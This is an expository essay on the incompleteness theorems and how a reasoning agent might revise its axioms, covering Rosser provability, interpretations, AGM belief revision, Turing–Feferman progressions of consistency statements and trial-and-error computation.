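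A theory that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is complete, consistent and sound, but no program can list its axioms, so no mechanical reasoner could use it. The incompleteness theorems require axioms that a program can list. They apply to an agent that keeps revising its axioms, because at any given moment a program has produced its current list. They need not apply to the set of beliefs the agent would settle on after endless revision, because that set may be one that no program can list.

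Q is enough arithmetic for the first theorem. The usual proofs of the second need a little more, since T must be able to reason about proofs in general. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) places the derivability conditions at IΣ₁ and, with ordinary codings, at a still weaker theory. Some interesting theories fall below the threshold. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete, and so is the first-order theory of the real numbers, which looks richer than arithmetic but cannot single out the whole numbers. A few deliberately weakened theories even prove their own consistency. Adding axioms to a theory that is subject to the theorems does not exempt it, as long as it stays consistent and a program can list its axioms. The theorems therefore apply to set theory, into which one can translate arithmetic, and to all such extensions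 of it.

The hypothesis about the provability predicate is the least obvious, and Rosser's work shows why it is needed. Say that A is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number proves ¬A. In a consistent theory, no provable sentence has a provable negation, so the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. Yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code number n, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if its code were no larger than n. PA can verify, by checking the finitely many numbers up to n, that none of them codes such a proof. This does not rule out a proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than n.

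Two provability predicates can pick out the same sentences while PA proves the consistency statement written with one and not the other. Logicians following Solomon Feferman call the second incompleteness theorem intensional because it depends on how one describes the set of provable sentences, as well as on which sentences are in it. A Rosser predicate always satisfies D1, so by Löb's argument it must violate D2 or D3. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) cites one that satisfies D3. The wording of the consistency statement matters too, and *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) distinguishes several versions that are not equivalent for unusual predicates. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs Rosser predicates that meet the original conditions of Hilbert and Bernays, and concludes that some sets of conditions do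 not suffice for some versions of the theorem.

The Rosser example suggests that the second theorem is more than an artefact of notation. An agent that proves its "Rosser consistency" has learned nothing about whether its axioms contradict each other. The standard consistency sentence does express that they don't, but the agent cannot prove it.

### Why a proof of one's own consistency would be no evidence

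Suppose an agent searching through the proofs of T found a proof of Con(T). An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including Con(T), so finding the proof would not be evidence that T is consistent. This was clear before Gödel. His second theorem adds that, if T meets the theorem's hypotheses, such a proof exists only if T is inconsistent. The agent should therefore take the discovery as a reason to stop using T.

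Evidence for a system's consistency has to come from outside the system, which the theorem allows. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a principle of induction along an ordering called ε₀, which extends beyond the natural numbers. PA does not prove this principle, but anyone who finds it evident has a good argument that PA is consistent. Set theory also proves Con(PA), but that would hardly reassure someone who seriously doubted PA, since set theory contains everything PA asserts and much more. If PA were inconsistent, set theory would be too, and it would still prove Con(PA).

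A theory's proof of its own *in*consistency is no more reliable. If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), so the theory U = T + ¬Con(T) is also consistent. U proves that T is inconsistent, and since every proof in T is also a proof in U, U proves that it is itself inconsistent, which is false. U is unsound because it proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in T, when no number does. An agent that had revised its axioms to U could search for that contradiction forever, and its axioms would never prove that the search would fail.

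## How can the move from one axiom system to another be described formally?

The step from PA to PA + ¬Con(PA) adds one axiom, keeps every old theorem and introduces no contradiction, yet it makes the theory unsound. Logicians describe such steps using several relations between the old theory and the new one, which differ in how much they guarantee.

### Extensions

A theory T′ *extends* T if T′ proves everything that T proves. PA extends Q, and adding the axiom "1 is not even" to the theory of even numbers also gives an extension. An extension of a consistent theory can be inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language and so extends every theory in that language.

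A *conservative* extension is much safer. An extension T′ of T is conservative if it proves no new statements in T's own language, although it may prove many in a larger one. Suppose we add to PA a symbol for exponentiation, with the axioms x⁰ = 1 and xʸ⁺¹ = xʸ × x. PA can already define exponentiation from addition and multiplication, using a coding trick of Gödel's. Replacing the new symbol with its definition throughout a proof gives a proof in PA. The new theory therefore proves nothing about addition and multiplication alone that PA did not prove.

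A conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent. If the extension were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, a statement in the old language, so the old theory would prove it too. For the same reason, the extension proves no falsehoods in the old language unless the old theory already did. But it cannot settle any question in that language that the old theory leaves open. An agent that wants to settle one needs a non-conservative extension, which carries a larger risk of error.

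For larger steps, logicians usually try to prove *relative consistency*, meaning that if T is consistent, then so is T′. The proof has to take place in some theory, preferably a weak one that even people who doubt T accept. In 1938, Gödel announced a proof that if the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are consistent, they remain consistent when that axiom is added.

### Interpretations

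The standard way to prove relative consistency is to translate one theory into another. To translate a theory V into a theory U, we choose a formula of U that picks out the objects V is about, and a formula of U for each basic notion of V. We then restrict "for all" and "there is" to the chosen objects and leave "not" and "if … then" unchanged. This turns each sentence A of V's language into a sentence Aᵏ of U's language. The translation is an *interpretation* of V in U if U proves Aᵏ whenever V proves A.

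Joosten, Mikec and Visser (2024) use this definition in *Feferman Interpretability* and point out that equality, like any other notion, may get a new translation, so U must also prove the translated laws of equality. U must also prove that at least one chosen object exists.

If U is consistent and interprets V, then V is consistent. If V proved both A and ¬A, U would prove their translations, Aᵏ and (¬A)ᵏ. Since the translation preserves negation, (¬A)ᵏ is ¬(Aᵏ), so U would be inconsistent. This argument gives a method for converting a contradiction in V into a contradiction in U, and a weak arithmetic can prove that the method works. If V has finitely many axioms, an agent that uses U can confirm the interpretation by proving one sentence in U, the translated conjunction of V's axioms.

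The classic example of changing an axiom comes from geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate, in its modern form, is that for any line and any point off it, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line. Hyperbolic geometry keeps Euclid's other assumptions but replaces this one with the assumption that there is more than one such line. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Axiomatic method*, the discovery of a geometry as elegant and meaningful as Euclid's drew the attention of 19th-century mathematicians to the deductive construction of theories.

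Neither geometry extends the other, because they contradict each other, but Euclidean geometry interprets hyperbolic geometry. Draw a circle in the Euclidean plane, translate "point" as "point inside the circle", and translate "line" as "chord without its endpoints". Any two points inside the circle lie on exactly one chord, so the axiom that two points determine a line becomes a Euclidean theorem. Take a chord AB and a point P inside the circle but off the chord. The chord through P and A meets AB only at A, and the chord through P and B meets it only at B. Both A and B lie on the circle, so neither counts as a point. At least two "lines" through P therefore never meet the "line" AB, as hyperbolic geometry requires.

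Distance also needs a new translation, because Euclid assumes that one can extend a line segment indefinitely, and a chord stops at the circle. If the circle has radius 1, a point at ordinary distance r from the centre gets the new distance ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. Along any radius, the points at r = 0, 1/2, 4/5 and 13/14 are now equally spaced, ½ ln 3 apart, and one can keep taking steps of this length forever without reaching the circle.

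With a suitable translation of angles, every axiom of hyperbolic geometry becomes a Euclidean theorem about chords. Eugenio Beltrami published models of this kind in 1868. They show that if Euclidean geometry is consistent, hyperbolic geometry is too. In that case, the parallel postulate does not follow from Euclid's other assumptions, since hyperbolic geometry would be inconsistent if it did. The models do not show which geometry describes physical space.

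### Two ways to extend PA

If PA is sound, it proves neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA), so an agent could add either one and still have a consistent system, though only PA + Con(PA) would be true. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency, so adding its own consistency statement to it would produce a contradiction. Because a consistent theory can become inconsistent in this way, proving that PA + Con(PA) is consistent requires a slightly stronger assumption than the consistency of PA, such as its soundness.

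In 1960, Solomon Feferman showed that PA interprets the false extension but not the true one.

To interpret PA + ¬Con(PA) in PA, we consider two cases inside PA. If PA is inconsistent, ¬Con(PA) holds, and we leave every sentence unchanged. If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA), by the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove about itself. Any consistent theory has a model, meaning a collection of objects that satisfies its axioms. PA can define a model of PA + ¬Con(PA) with arithmetical formulas, and we translate each sentence as a statement about that model. PA does not prove which case holds, but a single translation can cover both. For example, "x + y = z" becomes "either PA is inconsistent and x + y = z, or PA is consistent and z is the sum of x and y in the model". PA proves the translated axioms in each case, so it proves them without assuming either one.

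This also holds for theories other than PA. Joosten and colleagues write A ▷ B for the statement that T + A interprets T + B, and discuss the principle A ▷ B → A ▷ (B ∧ □¬A). If A and B are both trivial truths, the principle implies that T interprets T + ¬Con(T). The principle holds for every theory that has a reasonable set of axioms and interprets a certain weak arithmetic.

A short argument by contradiction shows that PA does not interpret PA + Con(PA). Assume that PA is consistent and that it does.

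1. PA then also interprets the smaller theory Q + Con(PA), which has only eight axioms.
2. The proofs of the eight translated axioms, and of the few facts about equality that the translation needs, use only finitely many axioms of PA. Call this finite set S.
3. PA proves Con(S), because PA can prove the consistency of any particular finite set of its own axioms. (It cannot prove the general statement that all such sets are consistent.)
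4. PA can verify that the interpretation turns a contradiction in Q + Con(PA) into one in S, so PA proves that Q + Con(PA) is consistent.
5. If PA were inconsistent, some number would code a proof of a contradiction. Q could check that number and prove ¬Con(PA), which would make Q + Con(PA) inconsistent. PA can prove this too.
6. From steps 4 and 5, PA proves Con(PA), which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

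An agent that worked from PA and adopted a new theory only when PA interpreted it would therefore accept ¬Con(PA) as an axiom and reject Con(PA). Interpretation preserves consistency, but sometimes by changing what the words mean. In the model from the second case above, the "numbers" include extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which counts as a proof of a contradiction. For each ordinary number, PA + ¬Con(PA) still proves, as PA does, that the number does not code such a proof.

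Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that the consistency of PA amounts to this series of separate statements, and that the single sentence Con(PA) is stronger. On either reading, ¬Con(PA) is false of the ordinary numbers if PA is consistent.

The form of an axiom affects whether the agent can discover that it is false. Con(PA) is the statement that every number passes a certain mechanical check. If a statement of this form is false, some number fails the check, and PA can prove that it does. Adding the statement to PA would then produce a contradiction, which the agent could find by searching. Such a statement is therefore true if it is consistent with PA. A false claim that some number fails the check, such as ¬Con(PA), may never lead to a contradiction, because the agent can test only finitely many numbers.

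### Removing axioms

An agent that does find a contradiction has to give something up, and none of the relations above helps it choose what. The standard theory of such choices comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and goes by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that already contains all its own logical consequences. There are three ways to change K:

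- *Expansion*, K + A, adds A and everything that then follows, even if the result is inconsistent.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ A, removes enough sentences that A no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K ∗ A, adds A and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent, provided that A is not itself contradictory.

The *Levi identity*, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two: K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A. The agent first stops believing that A is false and then adds A.

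Suppose an agent believes three sentences, "every prime is odd", "2 is not odd" and "7 is prime". It then learns that 2 is prime. The first two sentences imply that 2 is not prime, so the agent has to drop one of them. A *remainder* is a largest possible part of the old beliefs that is consistent with the new sentence. One of the two remainders here contains "every prime is odd" and "7 is prime", and the other contains "2 is not odd" and "7 is prime".

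Logic alone does not determine which remainder to keep. AGM therefore uses *epistemic entrenchment*, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. If "2 is not odd" ranks higher than "every prime is odd", the agent keeps the second remainder and adds "2 is prime". If the agent has no preference, it can keep only what the two remainders share, "7 is prime".

The example uses a short list of sentences, but AGM applies to sets that contain all their consequences. Suppose such a set K contains ¬A, and take any sentence B. K then also contains "¬A or B" and "¬A or not B", since both follow from ¬A. Every remainder keeps at least one of these two sentences, so an agent that keeps a single remainder and then adds A must believe either B or not-B. Since B could be any sentence, the agent would end up with an opinion on every question in its language. If its beliefs still included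 the axioms of Q, no program could list all of them, by the first incompleteness theorem. Keeping only what all the remainders share removes too much, because the revised set then contains only the consequences of A. AGM's main proposal, *partial meet contraction*, selects some of the remainders and keeps what the selected ones have in common.

AGM specifies how to remove beliefs that conflict with a new sentence, but it takes the sentence itself as given. If the beliefs are the theorems of PA and the new sentence is ¬Con(PA), there is no conflict, so the contraction step removes nothing and the revision produces PA + ¬Con(PA).

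In *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, Andrews and San Mauro (2025) raise a different objection, that AGM requires consistency checks that no algorithm can perform. To find the remainders, an agent must determine which sets of beliefs are consistent with the new sentence, which AGM treats as a single step. A search through proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but otherwise it never ends, so it can't confirm that a set is consistent. For theories with enough arithmetic, the check is as hard as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

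I think this objection counts against using AGM as a procedure for a machine, but not against using it as a standard for judging the result of a revision. Andrews and San Mauro replace AGM's single step with a computable process that drops beliefs as contradictions appear and may need infinitely many stages to settle.

### Describing whole sequences of theories

In *A Formal System*, Pantelis (2015) proposes an "iterated axiomatic method" for describing a long series of changes to a theory, including where new axioms come from. The theory's statements are computer programs on a machine with finite memory. Under a typical axiom, if a program runs without an error on some input, then so does a longer program that contains it. The method involves deriving theorems from the current axioms, testing the axioms by running programs on particular inputs, and searching for new axioms, all in parallel.

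If the shorter program runs on a test input and the longer one fails, the system deletes the axiom. It also deletes every theorem whose recorded proof depends on that axiom, directly or indirectly. If someone finds a new axiom, the system adds it. If an axiom turns out to be provable from the others, the system relabels it as a theorem. After each change to the axioms, the search for theorems restarts.

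This method avoids some of AGM's difficulty in choosing what to remove, because a failed test refutes one particular axiom, whereas a contradiction in AGM may depend on several beliefs together. However, passing the tests does not prove an axiom sound.

Pantelis treats the sequence of theories as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time by a rule. While the axioms stay the same, the list of theorems grows until it contains everything derivable from them, which is a fixed point. Changing the axioms can move the system towards a different fixed point. He warns that the process could cycle or accumulate too many axioms to manage, and he leaves open whether it approaches a sound and complete theory. The method specifies in detail how to keep track of revisions, but it leaves the search for new axioms largely to a human.

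Ma, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Newton to Einstein*, try to formalize the choice of new axioms as well. When a theory fails to explain an observation, they look for a set of axioms that explains both the old and new observations and minimizes

(number of axioms) + α × (distance from the old axioms),

where α sets how much weight to give to staying close to the old theory. It is hard to define the distance. Counting changed characters would make replacing "and" with "or" a small change, although it can completely alter a rule. Their method instead asks a language model which of two candidate sets is closer in meaning to the original.

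Their most detailed example is the change from a flat Earth to a spherical one. The flat theory has three axioms: the Earth is flat, the Sun is approximately a point of light, and its rays travel in straight lines from a finite height. Three vertical sticks stand on a north–south line. The Sun is directly above the first stick, and the other two are about 2,226 and 4,452 kilometres from the first. The stated angles between the sunlight and the ground are 90°, 70° and 50°. On a flat Earth, the first two angles imply that the Sun is roughly 6,100 kilometres high, which would make the third angle about 54°. Replacing the first axiom with "the Earth is a sphere of radius R" gives the stated angles if R is 6,378 kilometres and the Sun is very far away. The new theory contradicts the old one, but approaches it as R grows without limit.

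The observations show only that the three old axioms cannot all be right. An agent could have kept the axiom that the Earth is flat and given up the one that rays are straight, so the choice of which axiom to drop still depends on something like AGM's entrenchment ordering.

The paper also covers the change its title refers to. In Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, measured in absolute time and three-dimensional space. The rewritten law describes motion without force in four-dimensional spacetime, using proper time, the time a clock moving with the object would measure. For this and the other historical cases, Ma and colleagues gave ChatGPT the names of the two fields and asked it to collect axioms for each and connect them by small changes. A human expert then checked and corrected the results. Because the outcomes of these changes were already known, the reconstructions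 are weak evidence that the method could discover a new theory.

The individual steps also guarantee less than an interpretation does. In the move from ray optics to wave optics, one step goes from flat wavefronts moving at constant speed to the full wave equation for electromagnetic fields. The step is justified on the grounds that such wavefronts are consistent with the equation, but they are also consistent with other equations, so the old axioms do not imply the new one.

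The automated experiments used logic games. In the main example, the system had to change the rules of a block-stacking puzzle so that a six-move task would take at most four. It used the language model GPT-4o mini to propose changes and found two solutions. Allowing several blocks to be lifted at once reduced the task to two moves, and allowing blocks to be pulled from the middle of a stack reduced it to four. This shows that the search can find useful changes to explicit rules. The puzzle is a poor test of scientific discovery, because relaxing its rules makes it easier, whereas a new physical theory also has to be right about the world. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot handle shifts that replace a whole set of axioms, and that a language model may misjudge the distance between complex theories.

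A third approach tracks a theory's interpretation as well as its axioms. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot religions*, distinguish between extending a theory and reinterpreting it. If an unprovable claim is true in a model of the theory, one can consistently add it as an axiom. If the claim is false in that model, making it true and provable requires changing the model and reinterpreting the theory. Extension can continue indefinitely, with new axioms added for one unprovable claim after another.

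In Pavlovic and Pavlovic's framework, a state consists of a theory and a reference model, which determines what counts as true. A theory "may be consistent but wrong", as they write in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, a revised version of the paper. PA + ¬Con(PA) is an example if the reference model is the ordinary natural numbers, because the new axiom is false in that model. An agent can make the axiom true only by switching to a model with extra "numbers". The framework does not determine which model is right.

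They also apply self-reference to explanations that change over time. The explanations are of processes that receive inputs, produce outputs and change their internal state. An explanation is a program that predicts the process's next output and specifies the explanation to use afterwards. A construction similar to the diagonal lemma shows that every process their universal language can describe has an explanation whose predictions match the process at every step. This explanation is testable, but no later behaviour of the process can refute it.

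They suggest that chatbots and other automated learners are likely to converge on unfalsifiable beliefs of this kind. Their proof shows that such explanations exist for a process that is already given, but it does not show that a learner would find one or that the process matches the outside world. They say they have tested the constructions only on toy examples.

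## Can a system close its gaps by repeatedly adding the axioms it lacks?

An agent that trusts PA can adopt Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, as a new axiom. The enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the agent can add that statement too, and carry on:

- T(0) = PA
- T(1) = T(0) + Con(T(0))
- T(2) = T(1) + Con(T(1)), and so on.

If PA is sound, all these axioms are true. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each theory is strictly stronger than the one before it, by Gödel's second theorem. Alan Turing studied how far such a sequence can go in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939.

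### Past the finite stages

The agent can pool the axioms of all these theories into one theory, T(ω). T(ω) proves Con(T(n)) for every number n, because that sentence is an axiom of T(n + 1). But a program can list the axioms of T(ω), so T(ω) does not prove its own consistency, and the agent can move on to T(ω + 1) = T(ω) + Con(T(ω)).

The labels on these theories are *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite ordinals 0, 1, 2, …, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, …, then ω·2, and much later ω^2, ω^ω and Gentzen's ε₀. Each ordinal is the shape of a *well-order*, a linear order in which no sequence descends forever. The usual order of the natural numbers has shape ω. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones (0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …) gives an order of shape ω·2. At an ordinal with an immediate predecessor, the agent adds an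 axiom stating that the preceding theory is consistent. At a limit such as ω or ω·2, which has no immediate predecessor, it combines the axioms from all earlier stages.

This recipe does not determine even T(ω + 1), because T(ω) can be described in many ways, as Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*. Con(T(ω)) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it has to refer to T(ω) through some program or formula that lists the theory's axioms. PA may be unable to prove that two programs list the same axioms, in which case the two consistency statements can differ in strength.

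An agent therefore works with *ordinal notations*, which are numbers or expressions that encode ordinals for use by a program. Turing and Solomon Feferman used Stephen Kleene's system O. In O, the number 1 denotes the ordinal 0, and if a denotes an ordinal, 2^a denotes the next one. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 16 therefore denote 0, 1, 2 and 3. If program number e outputs notations for an increasing sequence of ordinals, 3·5^e denotes the sequence's limit. Each finite ordinal has one notation, but ω has infinitely many, because infinitely many programs output 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on.

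The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define a theory T(a) for every number a, including numbers that are not notations. No program can decide which numbers are notations, since that depends on everything that other programs will ever output. But *Busy beavers gone wild* (2009) observes that the agent has to know that a is a notation to be sure that T(a) extends the original theory by consistency statements.

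### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing's theorem is about sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Turing showed that for every true sentence of this form, there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T(a) proves it.

The proof encodes the sentence in the notation. Let φ be "every number has P", and let e be the number of a program that, given n, checks the numbers from 0 to n. If they all have P, the program outputs the notation for n. If one of them lacks P, it outputs 2^(3·5^e), the notation for the stage just after the limit of its own outputs. A program can refer to its own number for much the same reason that a sentence can refer to its own code. Let S be the theory with notation 3·5^e, and let S′ = S + Con(S) be the next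 theory.

1. S pools the axioms of all the theories whose labels e outputs.
2. If some number lacks P, one of those labels belongs to S′. S then contains all the axioms of S′, including Con(S).
3. In that case S proves its own consistency, so S is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so PA proves that if S is consistent, every number has P.
5. S′ contains both PA and Con(S), so S′ proves φ.

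If φ is true, the program outputs 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on forever. The number 3·5^e is then a notation for ω, and S′ is a theory at stage ω + 1.

Turing wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". None of the five steps uses the assumption that φ is true. An agent could write the program for Goldbach's conjecture today and prove the conjecture in S′ a few lines later. It could do the same for a false sentence, but S′ would then be inconsistent. To trust S′, the agent has to know that 3·5^e is a notation, which means knowing that the program never finds a counterexample, and this is what φ states.

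The theorem also defeated Turing's hope of measuring a theorem's depth by the smallest ordinal needed to prove it. The consistency of a theory at a far later stage is itself a sentence of the form he considered, so the theory at some notation for ω + 1 already proves it. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, conclude that the strength of these theories depends heavily on the notation chosen, not just on the ordinal.

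### Feferman's theorem

Turing also considered adding the reflection principle, all the sentences □A → A, at each stage. He conjectured that this would eventually yield every true sentence of arithmetic, however many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in it. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but proved that it holds for a stronger principle. *Uniform reflection* for T contains, for every formula A(x), the axiom

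for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n).

Suppose the agent can prove that T proves A(n) for every number n. The sentences □A → A let it infer each A(n) separately. Uniform reflection also lets it infer that A(n) holds for all n. This imitates the *ω-rule*, an idealized rule for inferring a general statement from infinitely many premises, one for each number. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes Feferman's proof, which iterates uniform reflection along a carefully selected notation, as a simulation of this rule.

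Feferman's theorem covers sentences that Turing's does not, such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. A program searching for such a pair above a given n might never stop, because there may be none.

Feferman's original proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give shorter ones, and the simplest has three parts.

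1. For any sentence φ, they build a tree of finite attempts to refute φ. An infinite branch would be a complete refutation, so φ is true exactly when there is no infinite branch. They then arrange the attempts in a linear order that places each attempt after all its continuations. An infinite branch would be an infinite descent in this order, and φ is true exactly when the order is a well-order.
2. PA together with *transfinite induction* along this order proves φ. Transfinite induction says that if a property holds of an element whenever it holds of everything earlier, then it holds of every element.
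3. Iterating uniform reflection along the order, with one extra stage at the end, proves transfinite induction along it. Suppose the theory at stage b proves induction up to c, for each c before b. Uniform reflection at the next stage collects these results into one general statement, from which induction up to b follows. Löb's theorem justifies the argument, because it allows them to assume that PA proves the claim while they are proving it.

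They also determine how many stages are necessary. Every true sentence with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all", has a proof along some computable order of shape ω^n + 1. Three blocks thus need no more than ω + 1, and five need no more than ω^2 + 1. But some true sentence with 2n blocks has no proof along any order of shape ω^n or shorter that PA can verify is linear. For notations in O, stages below ω^ω suffice for all of arithmetic, and no smaller bound does. Pakhomov and colleagues give Feferman's own bound as the much larger ω^(ω^(ω+1)), although Walsh prints it slightly differently.

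In these results, the information comes from what one must already know about the order or path. In the first part of the proof, φ determines the order, and knowing that it is a well-order amounts to knowing φ. Feferman also found paths through O along which uniform reflection yields every arithmetical truth, but Walsh explains that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

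An agent could be more careful and move to a new stage only after its current theory proves, in some arithmetical form, that the label is a notation. Its theories would then remain sound if its starting point and tests were sound. But if a program makes all the choices and never withdraws an axiom, another program can list everything the agent will ever accept. By the first incompleteness theorem, that collection is either inconsistent or incomplete.

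### Which additions are natural?

Turing suggested restricting the notations to a few well-chosen ones, and logicians later made this work. If we start from a weak arithmetic and add consistency statements using the standard notations for ordinals up to ε₀, the theory at stage ε₀ proves the same sentences of Turing's form as PA. For PA + Con(PA), the corresponding stage is ε₀·2. So with these notations, the number of stages measures a theory's strength, as Turing had wanted.

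Nobody has a general definition of the notations for which this works. Georg Kreisel showed that an apparently harmless order can conceal an axiom. Given a sentence "every number has P", his construction keeps two numbers in their usual order unless a counterexample lies below the smaller one, in which case it reverses them. If the sentence is true, the result is the usual order of the natural numbers. If it is false, all the numbers above the smallest counterexample form an infinite descent. Transfinite induction along the order therefore implies the sentence. Taking Con(PA) as the sentence gives a "proof" of the consistency of PA by induction along an order of shape ω, whereas Gentzen's proof needed induction up to ε₀.

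Requiring the order to be easy to compute does not rule out such tricks. Beklemishev and Pakhomov modify Kreisel's order so that comparing two numbers takes barely more time than reading them. They also tried allowing only orders that finite-state machines can compare, and concluded that this does not solve the problem either.

In *On the inevitability of the consistency operator* (2017), Antonio Montalbán and James Walsh ask instead what is special about the axiom being added. They work over elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory with exponentiation but much less induction than PA, and consider every computable method f that turns a sentence φ into a sentence f(φ). They write Con(φ) for the statement that EA + φ is consistent. A method is *monotonic* if f(φ) implies f(ψ) whenever φ implies ψ.

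Provably, no monotonic method f always produces a sentence f(φ) strictly between φ and φ ∧ Con(φ) in strength. If, for every consistent φ, f(φ) is strictly stronger than φ and no stronger than φ ∧ Con(φ), then every true sentence follows from some true sentence θ for which f(θ) is equivalent to θ ∧ Con(θ).

To find θ, we start with any true sentence and add the true statement that no consistent sentence ζ implies f(ζ). We call the result ψ, and θ is the sentence "ψ, and if f(ψ) then Con(ψ)".

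- Since θ implies ψ, monotonicity ensures that f(θ) implies f(ψ). It also implies θ, so it implies Con(ψ).
- If ψ is consistent, ψ does not imply f(ψ), so "ψ and not f(ψ)" is consistent. That sentence implies θ, so θ is consistent too.

Both steps can be carried out in EA, given ψ, so f(θ) implies Con(θ). This means that f adds at least as much to θ as the consistency operator would.

The result depends on monotonicity, which means that the method preserves implication. Volodya Shavrukov and Albert Visser had already found a method whose output always lies strictly in between and that gives equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs, but it is not monotonic. Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced another apparent exception, *slow consistency*, which asserts the consistency of larger and larger fragments of PA, but only as far as a certain extremely fast-growing function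 has values. PA + slow consistency lies strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). Adding slow consistency is monotonic, but when φ implies that the function has a value everywhere, slow consistency for φ is equivalent to ordinary consistency.

Walsh later proved that a monotonic method whose outputs all have Turing's form either adds nothing to every sufficiently strong true input or adds at least consistency to every such input. He hoped for a similar result about adding consistency twice, three times and so on, but *Evitable iterates of the consistency operator* (Walsh, 2022) shows that this already fails at two. Some monotonic methods add one consistency statement for some true inputs and two for others, however strong the inputs become.

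The theorems are a reason to regard Con as the smallest uniform strengthening of a theory, but they assume a method of strengthening whose result depends only on what the theory implies. An agent choosing a particular new axiom about numbers or sets need not follow such a method.

### Does accepting a theory commit a reasoner to its reflection principle?

According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, anyone who accepts a theory T is already committed to its reflection principle, usually taken to be the uniform version. Someone who accepts every axiom of PA but thinks PA might prove a falsehood seems not to accept PA fully.

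*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a formal argument for the thesis from two principles, each harmless on its own. Roughly, *invariance* is the principle that provably equivalent lists of axioms carry the same commitments, and *reflection* is the principle that a reasoner who can show that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all among its axioms is committed to the statement that A(n) holds for all n.

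To combine them, take any particular numbers p and n. T proves "if p codes a proof of A(n), then A(n)", because either p codes such a proof and T proves A(n), or p does not and T proves that it does not. Adding all these conditionals to the axioms therefore produces no new theorems, and T can prove this. By invariance, the longer list carries the same commitments as T. By reflection, the longer list commits the reasoner to uniform reflection for T, which states that for all p and n, if p codes a proof of A(n), then A(n).

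Opponents of the thesis argue that a reasoner's grounds for accepting T may not justify anything beyond T. The philosopher Walter Dean makes this argument using finitism, the view that only reasoning about finite constructions is secure. William Tait identified finitist reasoning with a particular theory weaker than PA. A finitist who agrees with Tait has a principled reason to stop at that theory, but the thesis implies that this position is unstable.

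Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to EA gives exactly PA. According to the thesis, a reasoner who accepted EA because it distrusted unrestricted induction would therefore be committed to all the induction it had declined to accept. The reasoner can resist the formal argument by rejecting the reflection principle for commitments, accepting each conditional when it sees it but not a generalization over all of them. A defender of the thesis can reply that nobody accepts infinitely many axioms one at a time, and that whatever general reason supports them should support the generalization too.

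The answer seems to depend on why the reasoner accepted T. If it believes that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, uniform reflection fairly expresses that belief. If it adopted T because the theorems it had checked were correct, it has no comparable reason to trust the rest. Reflection can also turn a false belief into a contradiction, as it would for an agent that had accepted ¬Con(PA). A defender of the thesis could count this as an advantage, since the contradiction shows that one of the axioms was wrong.

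## What can a reasoner reach by adding and dropping axioms through trial and error?

The first incompleteness theorem limits any program that only adds axioms, but it need not apply to the final beliefs of a program that can also withdraw them. In March 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published neighbouring papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* about programs that give an answer but keep computing and may later change that answer.

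### Programs that may change their answers

An ordinary decision program for a set A takes a number x, prints "yes" or "no" depending on whether x belongs to A, and stops. Putnam's and Gold's programs instead have a current answer, g(x, t), at each time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The answer may change any finite number of times, but it must eventually settle on the right one. A set with such a program is *computable in the limit*. The program doesn't have to indicate when its answer is final, and in general it can't.

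Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* describes a trial-and-error program for checking whether a theory is consistent. It starts with the answer "consistent" and goes through the theory's proofs one by one. If it meets a proof of a contradiction, it changes the answer to "inconsistent" and stops. The answer it settles on is always right, but only "inconsistent" is conclusive.

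Some sets, such as the set of programs that never stop, are computable in the limit although no program can list them. We can compute this set in the limit by first answering that a given program runs forever, then changing the answer if it stops. If a program could list the set, we could solve the halting problem by running any given program while watching for it on the list, because it would eventually either stop or appear there.

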